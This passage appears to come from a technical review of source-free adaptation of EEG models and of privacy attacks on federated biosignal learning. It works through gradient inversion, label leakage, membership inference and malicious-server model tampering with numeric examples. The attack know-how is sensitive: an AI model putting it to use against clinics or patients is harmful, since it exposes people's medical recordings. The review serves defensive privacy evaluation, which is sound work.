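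| T-TIME, one network | 76.4% | 78.3% | 77.8% |
| T-TIME, five networks | 79.3% | 79.8% | 78.2% |
| Best method using source recordings | 78.8% | 80.1% | 78.9% |

With five networks, T-TIME roughly matches the best method that uses the source recordings. But that method used only one network, and it scores 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than a single T-TIME network. It also had all of the new user's trials in advance, which probably explains part of the difference. So for this task, going without the source data seems to lower the score by a point or two at most.

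SHOT's pseudo-labels improved results on photographs but worsened them on all three EEG datasets. The unadapted network misclassifies more than a quarter of the trials, and each person supplies at most 200 trials, so the class centres used to assign the pseudo-labels may be too unreliable to correct the network's errors.

Averages also hide large differences between individuals. In the dataset of 12 people, a single T-TIME network raised one person's accuracy from 72.4% to 94.8% and lowered another's from 69.8% to 66.9%.

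An update took at most 89 milliseconds per network on an ordinary processor, so a home computer can adapt the model without the new user's EEG leaving the house. On all three datasets, networks adapted to a person's first session and then left unchanged did better in the second session than unadapted ones (80.9% against 74.2% for the 14 people). The adapted weights therefore hold lasting information about their user, and a clinic that sends an adapted model back to its developer is also sending data about that patient.

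### PDCC: a stand-in for the source data

Many older adaptation methods compare source and target recordings directly, so they need some of each. *Prediction Consistency and Confidence-based Proxy Domain Construction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents PDCC, a three-stage method that keeps this approach but replaces the source recordings with selected target recordings.

1. The source group trains three simple classifiers on covariance features of its EEG.
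2. The classifiers predict a class for each of the target's trials. Trials on which the three agree confidently, together with their predicted labels, become the stand-in.
3. An older adaptation method then aligns the stand-in with all of the target's trials and predicts final labels.

The reasoning behind the second stage is that if source models classify a trial easily, it probably resembles the source data.

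PDCC averaged 76.9% on the nine people's two-choice task, 58.6% on a four-choice version, 77.6% on the 14-person dataset and 76.5% on the 12-person dataset. These scores were 3 to 8 points higher than SHOT's and 6 to 9 points higher than those of the best neural network that adapted with the source recordings. The second advantage may come from weak baselines. DANN, one of the networks that used source recordings, scored 70.1% on the nine people here but 75.4% in the T-TIME tests, where another method with source data reached 78.8%.

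The selection seems to matter less than its central place in the method suggests. Removing the stand-in while keeping the other parts lowered the average over the four datasets from 72.4% to 70.3%. Peng and colleagues also set a different selection threshold for each dataset, and 394 of 400 trials passed the one for the 12-person dataset. A clinic without labels would have no obvious way to choose a threshold.

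The published code is a better starting point for reusing the method than the paper, because the paper's confidence formula can't be right. When the three classifiers agree on a two-choice trial, the formula always gives 0.5, whether they assign their chosen class a probability of 51% or 99%.

### Spellers, seizures and emotions

Some brain-computer interfaces let people type by looking at flickering characters. The visual part of the brain responds at the frequency of whichever character the person is looking at, a response called the steady-state visually evoked potential (SSVEP). These spellers suit source-free adaptation well because users produce unlabelled data with every character they type.

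Guney, Kucukahmetler and Ozkan (2023), in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for SSVEP-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, retrain a network on its own pseudo-labels and also train it to give similar labels to strongly correlated signals. They test the method with 40 characters on two datasets, one of 35 people in a shielded laboratory and one of 70 people outside one. They measure performance in bits per minute, which combines speed and accuracy.

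In the laboratory, the method reached 201 bits per minute, equivalent to reading about 38 characters a minute without error. The best of three rivals that also adapt without labels reached 184. Outside the laboratory, the lead was small, at 145 to 142. The lead was much larger for short signals. With 0.4 seconds of EEG per character, the method reached 149 bits per minute in the laboratory, while the best rival reached 65. None of the rivals retrained a network using the source recordings, so the test doesn't measure how much performance the method loses by working without them.

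Seizure prediction is a harder case. According to *Domain adaptation for EEG-based, cross-subject epileptic seizure prediction*, the model has to distinguish EEG from the minutes before a seizure from EEG recorded between seizures. Adaptation is clearly needed, since the model trained on Helsinki newborns in the earlier example did little better than guessing on other groups. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Seizure Prediction* (2023) describes a method that fits a cluster to each class in the new patient's data, takes uncertainty into account and blends examples so that a single wrong pseudo-label does less harm. For the related task of telling seizure types apart, *Knowledge-Data Fusion Based Source-Free Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation for Seizure Subtype Classification* (2024) also uses some labelled target data.

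Adapting a model between whole datasets is harder still, because the equipment and the experiment change along with the people. In *Towards Practical Emotion Recognition*, Imtiaz and Khan (2025) trained an emotion classifier on one public EEG dataset and adapted it to another. Accuracy was 65.8% in one direction and 59.0% in the other, which was better than four other source-free methods but still far from reliable.

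### SPDIM: when the mix of sleep stages changes

Alignment can cause errors when people differ in how much time they spend in each class. Suppose a model separates wake from sleep by one number, with wake at −1, sleep at +1 and the boundary at 0. For someone who is awake for half the recording, the mean is 0. For a patient with insomnia who is awake for 80% of it, the mean is −0.6. Alignment moves the mean back to 0, which puts wake at −0.4 and sleep at +1.6. The wake windows are then much closer to the boundary, so ordinary variation will push more of them across it and the model will misclassify them as sleep.

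A mean of −0.6 could also come from a thick skull or a different amplifier, and alignment would then be the right correction. We can't tell from the mean alone whether it does.

Li, Kawanabe and Kobler (2024), in *SPDIM*, align each person's data and then learn how much of the alignment to undo. If $C_i$ is the covariance matrix that the network computes for window $i$ and $\bar{C}$ is the person's mean, the corrected matrix is

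$$\Phi^{1/2}\,\bar{C}^{-1/2}\, C_i\, \bar{C}^{-1/2}\,\Phi^{1/2} .$$

The correction $\Phi$ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the alignment unchanged. SPDIM then adjusts $\Phi$ for each person using the same kind of loss as SHOT, which favors confident but varied predictions, and keeps the rest of the network fixed. In the insomnia example, the ideal correction would move everything back by 0.6.

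Li and colleagues tested this on overnight recordings from 426 people in four public datasets, with five sleep stages. Among the 394 patients, alignment alone lowered balanced accuracy from 66.3% without adaptation to 64.9%, while SPDIM raised it to 69.9%. Among the 32 healthy sleepers, alignment alone raised accuracy from 68.3% to 70.1%, and SPDIM raised it to 73.5%.

The gain for patients is modest. AttnSleep, a network designed for sleep staging, reached 68.7% on them without adaptation, so choosing a better network may help nearly as much as adapting one. Li and colleagues also warn that noise and outliers can make SPDIM shift a person's data in the wrong direction. The main results do not include a method that uses the source recordings during adaptation.

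### Adapting with some labels: the A3E ensemble

If the new user can provide some labelled trials, the model no longer has to rely on its own guesses. *A3E* (Chen, Jia and Wu, 2024) combines such calibration data with three ways of protecting the source users. It aligns the new user's trials, adds copies that are 5% stronger or weaker, trains several networks on slightly disturbed versions, and combines their predictions. As in SAFE, training on disturbed versions is meant to make sabotage harder.

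In the central setting, the source users pool their recordings and pass on only a model. In the federated setting, they train the model with FedBS, described in the previous section, so they don't share recordings even among themselves. In the perturbed-data setting, they hand over the recordings after adding artificial noise, which is meant to stop a model from learning to identify the users.

The table shows averages over three datasets of imagined movements (with two, four and six choices) and over calibration sets containing 20% to 60% of the new user's data. The sabotaged signals contain disturbances equal to 1% to 5% of the signal's usual variation.

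| Setting | What the new user receives | Accuracy | Accuracy on sabotaged signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | A model trained on pooled recordings | 71.5% | 55.3% |
| Federated | A model trained without pooling | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| Perturbed data | The source recordings with added noise | 73.3% | 55.0% |

A network trained only on the new user's calibration data scored 55.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the central model, without the ensemble or the disturbances, scored 66.3%, so the source users' data added about 11 points. On deliberately corrupted signals, the fine-tuned model scored only 29.5%.

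Chen and colleagues say A3E beats methods that ignore privacy, but on the four-choice dataset this holds mainly for sabotaged signals. With ordinary signals, central A3E scored 68.8%, compared with 68.7% for the best standard adaptation method using the unprotected source recordings.

The perturbed-data setting has the highest ordinary accuracy, but it isn't source-free and looks the riskiest, because recordings leave their owners. Each person's noise is also the same in every trial, so an attacker could average many of that person's trials to cancel most of the changing brain activity, estimate the noise, and subtract it. In the earlier EEG matching study, a similar method that added a learned disturbance to each person's trials did nothing to stop an attacker who used covariances.

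### Receiving the weights or only the predictions

SHOT, T-TIME and SPDIM need the model's weights. In black-box adaptation, the source group keeps the model on its own server and returns only predictions. PDCC can work this way because its second and third stages use only the three classifiers' predicted probabilities from the source. For images, *Attracting and Dispersing* (2022) cites a black-box method called "Distill and fine-tune". Its name suggests that the recipient trains a new model to copy the source model's predictions, then fine-tunes it on the target data.

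| | The target receives the weights | The target receives only predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the new user's signal | Nobody outside the target site | Whoever runs the source model |
| What the source group gives away | Every parameter, permanently | Answers to the queries it accepts |
| What the target can retrain | Any part of the source model | Only a model of its own |

Black-box access better protects the people whose data trained the model, but it can expose the new user, who has to send EEG or features computed from it to the source group. PDCC's features are covariances, the same kind of data that attackers used to identify people in the EEG matching study. A hospital should therefore decide whose privacy is at greater risk before choosing between black-box access and sharing the model's weights. If the source group is a company and the target is one patient, sending the weights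 to the patient's clinic may be better, provided that the model has passed tests of what it reveals about the people it was trained on.

It is unclear how restricting access to the model affects accuracy. PDCC beat SHOT with less access, but the two used different features and classifiers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that T-TIME assumes people are willing to share their classifiers, and leave adaptation through a query interface to future work.

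Many of these papers claim privacy because adaptation doesn't use the source recordings. Imtiaz and Khan write that adaptation without source data works by "inherently protecting individual privacy". The abstract of *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Seizure Prediction* says its method safeguards patients' information because it needs only the model's parameters. *An Enhanced Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Framework for Cross-Dataset EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) calls its method suitable for privacy-sensitive settings because it doesn't use labelled source data after pretraining. These claims, like the similar one for SAFE, don't establish that the model reveals nothing about the recordings.

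Peng and colleagues report accuracy, and Chen and colleagues report accuracy and resistance to sabotage, but neither group tries to extract information about the source users from what its method passes on. According to PDCC's abstract, each source person's model is trained separately, but the published algorithm first merges everyone's features into one training set, so the source people would have to share data with one another.

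### How adaptation fails

Adaptation can reinforce a model's mistakes. Suppose the model gives a window of light sleep a 40% chance of being wake and a 30% chance of being light sleep. The confidence term raises the larger probability, so after a few updates the model may give wake a 90% chance. The updates also change how it classifies similar windows.

This loss can do more damage when it is used to train more of the model. When Li and colleagues used it to retrain the whole sleep-staging network, accuracy was 27 points lower than when they trained only SPDIM's correction, and about 23 points lower than with the unadapted model. T-TIME also retrains every weight and performs well, but it was tested on two equally common classes and uses a modified loss.

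When classes are unequal, the loss can be lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Suppose 5% of a patient's windows come from the minutes before a seizure. A perfect model that predicted every window with certainty would have an average prediction of (0.95, 0.05) and a loss of −0.29. An equally certain model that raised the alarm on half the windows would have a loss of −1, the lowest possible. If the clinic adapted the detector on a day without seizures, the perfect model's loss would be 0, and any false alarm made with certainty would lower it.

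Even a mild class imbalance can make adaptation worse than no adaptation. Li and colleagues removed half of one class from the new users' data, leaving a ratio of two to one. On the nine-person dataset, the AUC was 78.9% without adaptation and 74.8% with SHOT without pseudo-labels. It was 72.9% with the source-based method that had done best on balanced data, so keeping the source recordings doesn't prevent this failure. T-TIME, which adjusts for imbalance, reached 81.7% with one network.

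Adaptation also works less well with small amounts of data. Liang and colleagues suggest that SHOT did less well on some of their smaller target sets because it needs a fairly large set. The speller experiments used at least 160 characters per person, and SPDIM used each person's entire recording. The researchers measured accuracy on these same data, so the results show how well a model labels signals it has already adapted to. T-TIME's second-session test is better evidence about future use.

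Without labels, a clinic can't measure accuracy. Rising confidence doesn't show that the model is improving, because the loss increases confidence even when the predictions are wrong. The clinic would do better to check the mix of predicted classes first. A detector that suddenly labels half the day as preceding a seizure has failed, and so has a sleep model that finds no deep sleep in a healthy teenager.

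A clinic can also check whether the predicted classes form distinct groups. Guney and colleagues use the silhouette score for this. If $a$ is a signal's average distance from others with the same predicted label and $b$ is its average distance from the nearest other group, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} .$$

Distances of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$ give a score of 0.75, while $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$ give −0.5, which suggests that the label is wrong. The method trains only on pseudo-labels with positive scores and stops when the average score no longer improves. It also uses that average to choose among six settings.

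The score's reliability depends on the quality of the signal. With one second of EEG, the score identified the most accurate setting for 20 of the 35 people in the laboratory and 36 of the 70 outside it. With 0.2 seconds, it did so for 10 of the 35 and 8 of the 70. Choosing at random among six settings would have been right for about 12 of the 70.

Disagreement between models is another warning sign. T-TIME estimates the relative accuracy of its five networks from how their predictions vary together, assuming their errors are independent. Networks trained on the same source people probably share many errors, so they can agree and still be wrong. The 2026 emotion-recognition framework also checks how well its model predicts the signal over time, and this check doesn't depend on the predicted emotion.

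These checks can't replace labels. Before relying on an adapted seizure detector, the clinic should have a neurologist label some of the patient's recording, including a seizure if there is one, and compare the adapted and original models on the labeled part. It should also keep the original model so it can switch back if the adapted one does worse.

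## Testing what model updates reveal

In a federated system, the server has the model it sent out and the update each client returned. From these it can sometimes reconstruct the recordings a client trained on. More often it can infer only how the client labelled those recordings, or whether they included a particular patient's data. An attack's success depends heavily on how the clients train, so one that works on updates from a headband may fail on updates from a hospital.

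### Recovering a trial by division

The simplest case is a single trial passing through a linear layer. Each unit of the layer multiplies the trial $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds a bias $b$, so its output is $a = w \cdot x + b$. Let $\delta$ be the error at this output, meaning the rate at which the model's loss $L$ rises as $a$ rises. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta\, x , \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta .$$

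The weight gradient is the trial multiplied by the error, and the bias gradient is the error itself. For the trial (12, −5, 8) with an error of 0.2, the client sends a weight gradient of (2.4, −1.0, 1.6) and a bias gradient of 0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the trial exactly.

*Recover User's Private Training Image Data by Gradient in Federated Learning* traces this formula to work by Phong and colleagues in 2017. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved that any input to a fully connected layer can be recovered this way, whatever the rest of the network looks like. A fully connected layer is a linear layer in which every unit receives every input value. Leaving out the bias term hides only the trial's scale and sign, because the weight gradient still has the trial's shape.

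Suppose the client trains on a second trial in the same step, (2, 4, −6) with an error of −0.1. This adds (−0.2, −0.4, 0.6) to the weight gradient and −0.1 to the bias gradient. The totals are now (2.2, −1.4, 2.2) and 0.1, and dividing the first by the second gives (22, −14, 22), which matches neither trial. Averaging the two trials' gradients instead of adding them would halve both totals and give the same result.

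The answer still says something about the two trials. It is twice the first trial minus the second, and these multipliers, 2 and −1, sum to 1. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, show that this always holds. If unit $j$ has error $\delta_{ij}$ on trial $i$, division gives

$$u_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, x_i , \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{\sum_k \delta_{kj}} , \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{ij} = 1 .$$

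With two trials, every unit's answer therefore lies on the straight line through them. A second unit with errors of 0.3 and 0.1 would give (9.5, −2.75, 4.5), and the server could draw the line through the two units' answers. Both trials would be somewhere on that line, but the server could not work out where from these answers alone.

This makes the search much smaller for long signals. Eight EEG windows in the 19-channel format described earlier contain 194,560 values. If the first layer is fully connected and has at least eight units with usable gradients, the server may need to find only 56 numbers, seven for each window. Without added noise, the server can often work out the number of trials from the gradient too.

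Many EEG networks, including EEGNet, start with convolutional layers, which slide a small filter along the signal. Dividing the gradients of a later fully connected layer therefore recovers that layer's input, an embedding of the trial rather than the raw signal. If the client aligned its signals before feeding them to the network, even a perfect attack on the first layer would recover only the aligned signals.

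### Gradient matching in deeper networks

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) introduced a more general attack. The attacker starts with a random signal $x'$ and label $y'$, computes the gradient they would produce and compares it with the client's gradient $g$. It then adjusts the signal and label to reduce the difference, often over thousands of repetitions:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; \bigl\lVert \nabla_w L(x', y') - g \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

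The attacker recovers the client's trial if only one signal could have produced the gradient and the search finds it. Neither condition is guaranteed, and the search can settle on a wrong signal whose gradient is close to the client's. Geiping and colleagues changed the method to compare only the direction of the gradients and disregard their size, and added a preference for smooth images.

Larger batches make matching harder because the attacker must recover more signals from an update of the same size. Multiple local steps also make it harder, because the server receives only their total, not the parameter values at which the client computed the later gradients. An attacker can replay the client's training for each guess, which is slow, or approximate it. *AGIC* (Xu, Hong and Huang, 2022) used an approximation to reconstruct images from updates covering several steps. With eight steps,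 it ran five times as fast as an attack that replayed them.

Batch normalisation can hinder or help the attacker. While a client trains, its normalisation layers keep a running mean and variance for each feature. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* that earlier attacks treated these values as fixed. In ordinary training they change with every batch, so an attacker who assumes they are fixed compares gradients from a slightly wrong model, and the errors build up over the steps.

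But if the client uploads a normalisation layer's running values, the server can use them to calculate statistics of the client's data. A typical layer multiplies the old mean by 0.9 and adds 0.1 times the mean of the new batch. If a feature's mean goes from 2.0 to 2.3 after a single batch, the batch's own mean was (2.3 − 0.9 × 2.0) / 0.1 = 5.0. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used the uploaded statistics to build an attack that works on some clients. This gives some support to SAFE's choice to keep normalisation layers on the device during training, though how much that protects an EEG is unknown.

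The stage of training matters because a trained model makes small errors on most trials. If one trial in a batch has an error of 0.001 and another has an error of 0.5, the second makes up 99.8% of the result of the division. Updates late in training may therefore protect typical patients fairly well but expose someone with a rare rhythm.

### TS-Inverse and reconstruction of time series

Most research on gradient inversion uses images. In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested it on time series from three electricity-use datasets and one air-quality dataset. The clients trained networks to forecast the next day or two from the previous one to five days. Each client took one gradient step, usually on a single example, and sent the gradient to an honest-but-curious server that had similar data of its own.

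TS-Inverse adapts gradient matching to this kind of data. The attacker first trains a network on its own data to predict each reading's probable range from a gradient. The attacker then runs the matching search with penalties for readings that fall outside that range or depart from a daily cycle or a steady trend. For a single example, the attacker can also calculate the forecast target directly with the division formula.

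The table shows the error in the reconstructed past readings, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. A score of 0.1 means a typical value is off by about 10%.

| Network | Smart meters, best earlier attack | Smart meters, TS-Inverse | Air quality, best earlier attack | Air quality, TS-Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |
| Convolutional | 0.027 | Under 0.001 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
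| Temporal convolutional, with dropout | 0.743 | 0.194 | 0.728 | 0.509 |

Older attacks already recovered the data almost perfectly from a fully connected network's updates. The temporal convolutional network was much harder to attack, partly because it uses dropout, which switches off random units during training. On the air-quality data, the reconstruction error for this network fell by less than a third, although Meijer and colleagues claim an improvement of at least two to ten times. Against recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time and retain only part of it, TS-Inverse recovered the general trend but not the details.

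Larger batches made the clients' data harder to reconstruct. Without the penalties, the reconstruction error on smart-meter data rose from 0.208 for one example to 0.278 for two and 0.777 for four. On another electricity dataset, the penalties cut the error for four examples from about 0.5 to as little as 0.124. However, the researchers chose the strength of the penalties by checking the reconstructions against the true data, which a real attacker couldn't do, and these results come from only two runs.

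In another of their tests, clients sent only the sign of each gradient value. Attacks based on matching failed on the fully connected network, with errors above 1, but an attack that used a network trained to convert gradients into data still reached an error of 0.324. This matters because many clients train with Adam, an optimiser whose first step from a fresh start moves almost every parameter by the same amount, so the update contains little more than the gradient's signs. Using Adam prevents the simple division from working, but this result is a reason not to rely on it for protection.

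### The missing test on EEG and ECG

Nobody appears to have published a reconstruction of an EEG or ECG from a federated update. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for EEG-Based Biometric Recognition in AI-Enabled Epilepsy Detection* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a protocol to hide clients' gradients and tests it on the CHB-MIT seizure recordings. The abstract reports reliable seizure detection and "strong privacy protection" but doesn't quantify how much of an EEG an attacker could recover, with or without the protocol.

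Some evidence of leakage from medical waveforms comes from split learning, in which a client runs the first layers of a network and sends their output to the server. *SoK* (2024), a review of security research on medical AI, cites a study in which these outputs preserved the timing of the waveform, which increased the risk of leakage. A federated client sends model updates instead of these outputs, so the finding doesn't show what the updates reveal.

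Results on images can't substitute for tests on physiological signals. In Meijer and colleagues' tests, favoring smooth reconstructions, which helps with images, made the reconstruction of a time series worse, raising the error from 0.002 to 0.029 in one comparison. The same may happen with an ECG, which has a sharp spike in every beat. TS-Inverse also relies on a daily cycle of fixed length, whereas heartbeats vary in length and much of an EEG doesn't repeat.

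Published systems differ a lot in how exposed they look. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Quantum-inspired Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Privacy-Aware Federated Biosignal Learning*, classify single heartbeats of 187 samples but do not report testing any attack, despite the title. Their standard comparison network looks less exposed than its fully connected design suggests. It has only 18,485 parameters, so its first layer can have at most 98 units, while each training step uses 128 beats. That is too few units for an attacker to work out the space the beats span, even from a single step, and each client takes many steps before it sends an update.

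*Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (Akyol, Szeląg et al., 2026) names gradient inversion as a threat and adds noise to counter it. One of its networks has 512 units in the first layer, and its smallest simulated hospital has 27 recordings. If that hospital took one plain gradient step and added no noise, the server could reduce its search for the recordings from 324,000 unknown values to 702. Training for five epochs per round with Adam, as the hospital did, makes the attack harder, but the smallest hospital is still the right place to start testing.

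A test on ECG also needs a baseline, because heartbeats look alike and an attacker who ignored the update and guessed an average beat might already have a low error. A more informative test is to give the reconstruction to a matching model, like those trained on hospital archives, and count how often the model finds the right patient. If the average beat does just as well, the attacker learned nothing about that person from the update.

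### Label leakage

Labels are often easier to recover from a model update than the signal. In a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the output-layer bias gradient for a single example is, for each class, the predicted probability minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Only the true class has a negative gradient, so the sign reveals the label. For example, if a seizure detector assigns a 30% probability of seizure to a window that contains one, the gradient is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for "seizure" and 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 for "no seizure".

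For a batch, the server gets the average. Suppose an untrained detector gives every window a 50% chance and three of ten windows contain a seizure. The average gradient for "seizure" is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the server can work backwards:

$$\text{seizure windows} = 10 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = 3 .$$

Once the model has learned something, its predictions vary and the server has to estimate their average. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) describes several ways to do this, including iLRG, which works much less well as the model becomes more accurate.

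Bock, Hopp and colleagues (2025), in *Label Leakage in Federated Inertial-based Human Activity Recognition*, tested five label-leakage attacks using data from wearable motion sensors. The WEAR dataset has 18 people doing 18 outdoor sports activities, and the Wetlab dataset has 22 people doing nine laboratory tasks, such as cutting and peeling. Each client was one person, and the server had trained its models on everyone else's data. It also had the number of one-second windows each update covered, usually 100.

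The table shows the share of labels recovered, with every activity counting equally. The values are averages over two networks and the three attacks that use the output layer's biases.

| How the client fills a batch | WEAR, untrained model | WEAR, trained model | Wetlab, untrained model | Wetlab, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order of time | 98.6% | 80.7% | 81.7% | 70.8% |
| Equal numbers of each activity | 70.1% | 71.0% | 68.3% | 65.9% |
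| Shuffled | 48.5% | 71.2% | 37.8% | 46.7% |

Batches in time order leak the most because they often contain only one activity. The averages make shuffling look safer than it is, because an attacker would use the best method. On untrained models with shuffled batches, iLRG recovered about 97% of the labels on WEAR and 81% on Wetlab. Splitting the 100 windows into several training steps left the risk about the same. Using 500 windows reduced it, but the server could still often tell which activities had occurred.

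Bock and colleagues suggest that devices wait until they have recorded most of the activities and then shuffle them. This makes sense for sport but doesn't help much with diagnoses. A person with a healthy heart never collects a varied set of arrhythmias, and whether any abnormal beats occurred is exactly what the person may want to hide. Rare diagnoses may be more exposed if the training gives them extra weight, as Lin and colleagues' does for rare heartbeats, because this enlarges their effect on the gradient. (Bock and colleagues warn of this but didn't test it.)

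Some of the personalised systems described earlier keep the output layer on the device, which withholds the gradients that these attacks use. Models that learn without labels have no labels to leak, but their updates may still reveal the signal.

### Membership inference from updates

An attacker can test whether a client trained on a certain recording by computing the gradient that the recording would produce and checking whether the client's update points in the same direction. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct any data to do this.

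In the two-trial example, the combined weight gradient was (2.2, −1.4, 2.2). The attacker can compare its direction with that of a candidate trial's gradient using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The first trial scores 0.98 and the second 0.56, while a trial the client never used, (1, 6, 3) with a positive error, scores 0.02. Division failed to recover either trial from this update, but the cosine distinguishes both from the unused trial.

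In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell which scans a centre had used to train a model that turns head MRI scans into artificial CT scans. Four centres trained the model for 20 rounds of one epoch each. The attack compared each candidate scan with the update from the centre suspected of training on it, and used the other centres' updates to estimate how the scan would score if that centre had not trained on it. The attack's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99 at all four centres.

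The same study tried gradient matching under conditions that favoured the attacker, with only one image slice in each batch. The attack recovered the rough outline of a head and no identifiable detail. So a system can resist reconstruction and still reveal who was in the training data, and a team that tests only reconstruction would miss this.

The attacker in this study had the original scans, which Raggio and colleagues acknowledge is the best case for an attack. Someone trying to expose an epilepsy patient would more often have a recording of that patient from another day or device. A test on biosignals should include both situations. Its non-members should come from the same hospital as its members, because otherwise the attack could score well just by detecting differences between the hospitals' amplifiers. For the reasons given in the first section, the test should report the true positive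 rate at a low false positive rate as well as the AUC.

Secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates from the server, lowered the AUC to between 0.23 and 0.56. Raggio and colleagues call these values near random, but an attacker could turn an AUC of 0.23 into 0.77 by reversing the ranking. The 0.23 comes from a centre with only 15 patients, so it may well be due to chance, and a larger test could show whether it is.

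Bock and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Presotto and colleagues showing that, for wearable devices, such attacks can reveal whether a user took part in training an activity-recognition model. In many wearable systems, the account that sends the update already reveals this to the server. The attacks matter more when a hospital sends the update, because they could reveal whether one patient among thousands was in the training data.

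### Servers that alter the model

Besides inspecting the updates it receives, a dishonest server can send out a model designed to make private data easier to recover from them.

The usual method is to make a unit respond to a single trial. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and then pass no gradient from that trial. Suppose the server sets one unit to add up a trial's values and subtract 10. The trial (12, −5, 8) adds up to 15, so the unit is active, while (2, 4, −6) adds up to 0, so the unit outputs zero. With the same errors as before, the unit's gradients are (2.4, −1.0, 1.6) and 0.2. Dividing the first three values by 0.2 gives the first trial exactly, even though the client trained on both.

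A second unit that adds 5 instead of subtracting 10 is active for both trials. If the next layer gives both units the same weights, the server can subtract the first unit's gradients from the second's. This leaves (−0.2, −0.4, 0.6) and −0.1, and dividing the first by the second gives (2, 4, −6). With hundreds of units set to different thresholds, the server can separate many of the trials in a large batch.

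The Robbing the Fed attack inserts two fully connected layers in front of the model to recover training data from its updates. It did best of the nine attacks that Zhu and colleagues compared, but the extra layers made the shared model train much worse. *No More Guessing* (April 2026) presents a newer attack that changes the model's parameters. According to Bouros and Liavas, it uses ReLU units to isolate individual records and lets the attacker verify that it has done so. Verification could matter a lot for EEG, because people can usually see when a reconstructed photograph is wrong, but a wrong EEG may look as plausible as the right one.

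Clients may be able to detect this kind of server because they receive the altered model. They can refuse any model whose layers differ from the agreed design. They can also check for a sudden loss of accuracy on their own data, and for sets of units with nearly identical weights and evenly spaced biases, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. The four hospitals in the earlier example could also compare digital fingerprints of the model they receive in each round to check that the server sent them all the same one.

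The most direct check is for a client to attack its own update before sending it. The client can divide each unit's weight gradient by that unit's bias gradient, do the same with the differences between units' gradients, and see whether any result matches one of its own trials. It has the true recordings, so a match is easy to recognise. With several local steps, it would have to check the gradient of each step. This catches only attacks that work by division, and a server operator who knows about the check may try to avoid it.

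### Why researchers disagree about realistic attacks

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues concluded that averaging gradients over several images or several steps does not protect users. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues ran nine attacks in what they considered a realistic federation and concluded that none could effectively recover clients' private data, even with no defences. Many of these attacks produced good images from the gradient of a single example but failed when clients trained on batches and updated the model several times before sending back the result.

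The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), Huang, Gupta and colleagues had already found that some attacks rely on strong assumptions and are much weaker without them. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found the same for assumptions about batch normalisation, but their own attack recovered images from clients they call "high-risk", even after a full epoch of training. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), more recent attacks handle larger batches and combine information leaked over many rounds.

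The table lists the assumptions that seem to matter most.

| Condition | Easier for the attacker | Harder for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trials behind one update | One or a few | Thousands |
| Local training | One gradient step | Several epochs |
| Normalisation statistics | Fixed, or sent to the server | Changing and kept on the device |
| The server's own data | Similar recordings | None |
| The server's behaviour | It alters the model | It sends the agreed model |
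| What the attacker wants | A label, or proof of membership | The signal itself |

Zhu and colleagues' conclusion is convincing for an honest server trying to reconstruct images from a client with plenty of data. But their title and abstract refer to privacy attacks in general, which is too broad. Raggio and colleagues' membership attack worked on clients that trained for a whole epoch at a time, and Bock and colleagues recovered labels after several local steps.

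A large hospital falls in the right-hand column for the first two conditions, so an honest server would probably struggle to recover any one of its recordings. Testing whether updates reveal membership or rare diagnoses is more pressing there. Sun and colleagues place federated learning in the second of four grades of protection, because it isolates the recordings but sets no strict limit on gradient inversion, membership inference or attribute inference.

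A headband that sends an update after every session is much closer to the case in the left-hand column. Each update covers one person and perhaps one kind of activity, and the company that runs the server has plenty of similar recordings to train an attack on. Adapting a model to a new patient can create the same situation inside a hospital. Sysoykova and colleagues' seizure system, for example, needs a few labelled segments from each new patient. If those segments ever make up a whole update, attack tests should start with that update.

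## Testing what a released model or its embeddings reveal

A finished model blends information from everyone in its training data, so it usually reveals less about any one person than a single client's update does. But far more people may examine it, sometimes with attacks invented after its release.

Foundation encoders are the clearest case for this testing because developers reuse them for many tasks. Some developers publish the whole encoder, while others keep it on their own servers and return only embeddings or a single score, such as a signal-quality rating.

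### Membership tests on ECG encoders

Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested whether an attacker could tell whose ECGs were used to train an encoder. They trained four kinds of encoder separately on each of five public datasets. SimCLR and TS2Vec are contrastive, which means they learn to give similar embeddings to two distorted copies of the same ECG window and different embeddings to other windows. The other two are masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of a window.

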